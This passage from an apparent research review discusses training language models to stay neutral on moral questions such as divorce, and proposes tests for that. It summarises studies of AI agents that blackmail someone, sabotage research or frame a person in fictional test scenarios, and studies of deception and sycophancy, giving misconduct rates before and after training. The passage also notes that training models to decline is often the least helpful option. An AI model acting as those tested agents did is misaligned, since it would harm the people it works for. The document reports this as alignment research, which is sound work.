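Developers can also train a model on an explanation of how it should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this with older Claude models. They mainly tested the models in fictional situations where a model working as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

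The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they produced the examples with extra instructions that made the assistant reason about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked at least as well, even though it was very different from the tests. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

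Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Misconduct was 19% without the rewriting and about 1% with it. This supports the lesson from Engels and Nanda that changing replies can work much better than filtering them.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, written to resemble ordinary pre-training text. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

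To teach neutrality this way, a developer might write documents explaining that one assistant talks to millions of people and shouldn't steer them all toward the same view of marriage, and add conversations in which the assistant gives that reason when it sets out several views. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on such documents gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Pew's question is of the second kind, so a model might describe Claude as reserved on divorce and then give its own verdict.

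### Does trained neutrality carry over?

Evidence on how far alignment training generalises is mixed, and most of it concerns misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice carried over to agents with tools, but training on near-copies of the tests didn't improve results on separate audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

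Chen, Wen and Kirchner report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in audits with longer conversations. No existing benchmark measures neutrality on divorce, so training for it may be more like shaping a character than fixing a known failure.

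Studies also disagree about how much training on documents matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning, and found that different documents could lead to different values even when the fine-tuning was identical. So if every fine-tuning example showed restraint on politics, the documents might determine whether the model learned a rule about elections or a wider reluctance to steer people's values. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of misaligned documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and that neither good nor bad documents made much difference in realistic conversations. The benefits that Kutasov and colleagues saw may have lasted because their later reinforcement learning also aimed at harmless behaviour.

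A trained leaning in a model's opinions can spread to new topics and answer formats. Gaebler and colleagues changed models' views on abortion and religion without training on either, and Dierking and colleagues changed free replies by training on pairs of options. Neutrality may spread less easily, because the model has to recognise which new questions call for it. Pradhan and colleagues found gaps between policy and moral dilemmas and between advice and forced choice, which suggests that neutrality doesn't automatically carry over to new topics or formats. But they tested finished models, so their results can't show what neutrality training alone would have done.

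To test this directly, researchers could train a model to give balanced replies to political prompts only, then compare its answers from before and after training on three tasks: a general question about divorce, a request for advice from someone in an unhappy marriage, and Pew's three options in every order. The last task needs care because a single letter can't express a balanced account. If the trained model wrote fair summaries but still put 97% probability on "not a moral issue", as it had before training, then training would have changed how it talks about divorce but not which option it picks.

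### Which kinds developers can train and test

| Kind of neutrality | Training method | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | SFT on refusals works | Count refusals, and check for verdicts after the disclaimer |
| Describing the main views | SFT or rewards for balanced replies | Readers' approval and paired prompts, so far mostly on politics |
| Answering in proportion to opinion | Possible in theory, but usual preference tuning works against it | Distance from survey answers |
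| Answering from the user's framework | Group ratings have small effects | Whether the model can take an assigned side |
| Giving a view and marking disagreement | None shown in these experiments | None shown in these experiments |

The strongest evidence is that training can make a model decline to answer, though declining is often the least helpful choice. Training a model to describe the main views is also achievable, but a test built for political topics would need new questions and new raters before it could be used to assess advice about marriage. A third option is for a model to give each answer as often as people hold that opinion, and methods for testing this are much better developed than methods for training it. A developer could train on example replies in the right proportions, or use a strong penalty when training a model whose answers start out evenly divided.

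When a model answers from the user's own moral framework, existing tests check whether it can argue an assigned side, not whether it flatters the user. A model that gives its own view and notes that others disagree would need a different test, one that measures whether users weigh the opposing argument or just adopt the model's view.

Describing the main views is the best default, but developers should still test whether the assistant makes exceptions when it should. They could pair the general question about divorce with one from a woman whose husband beats her, and check that the assistant sets out several views in the first reply but gives a plain answer in the second. Training only on balanced replies could make the second reply worse even as it improves the first.
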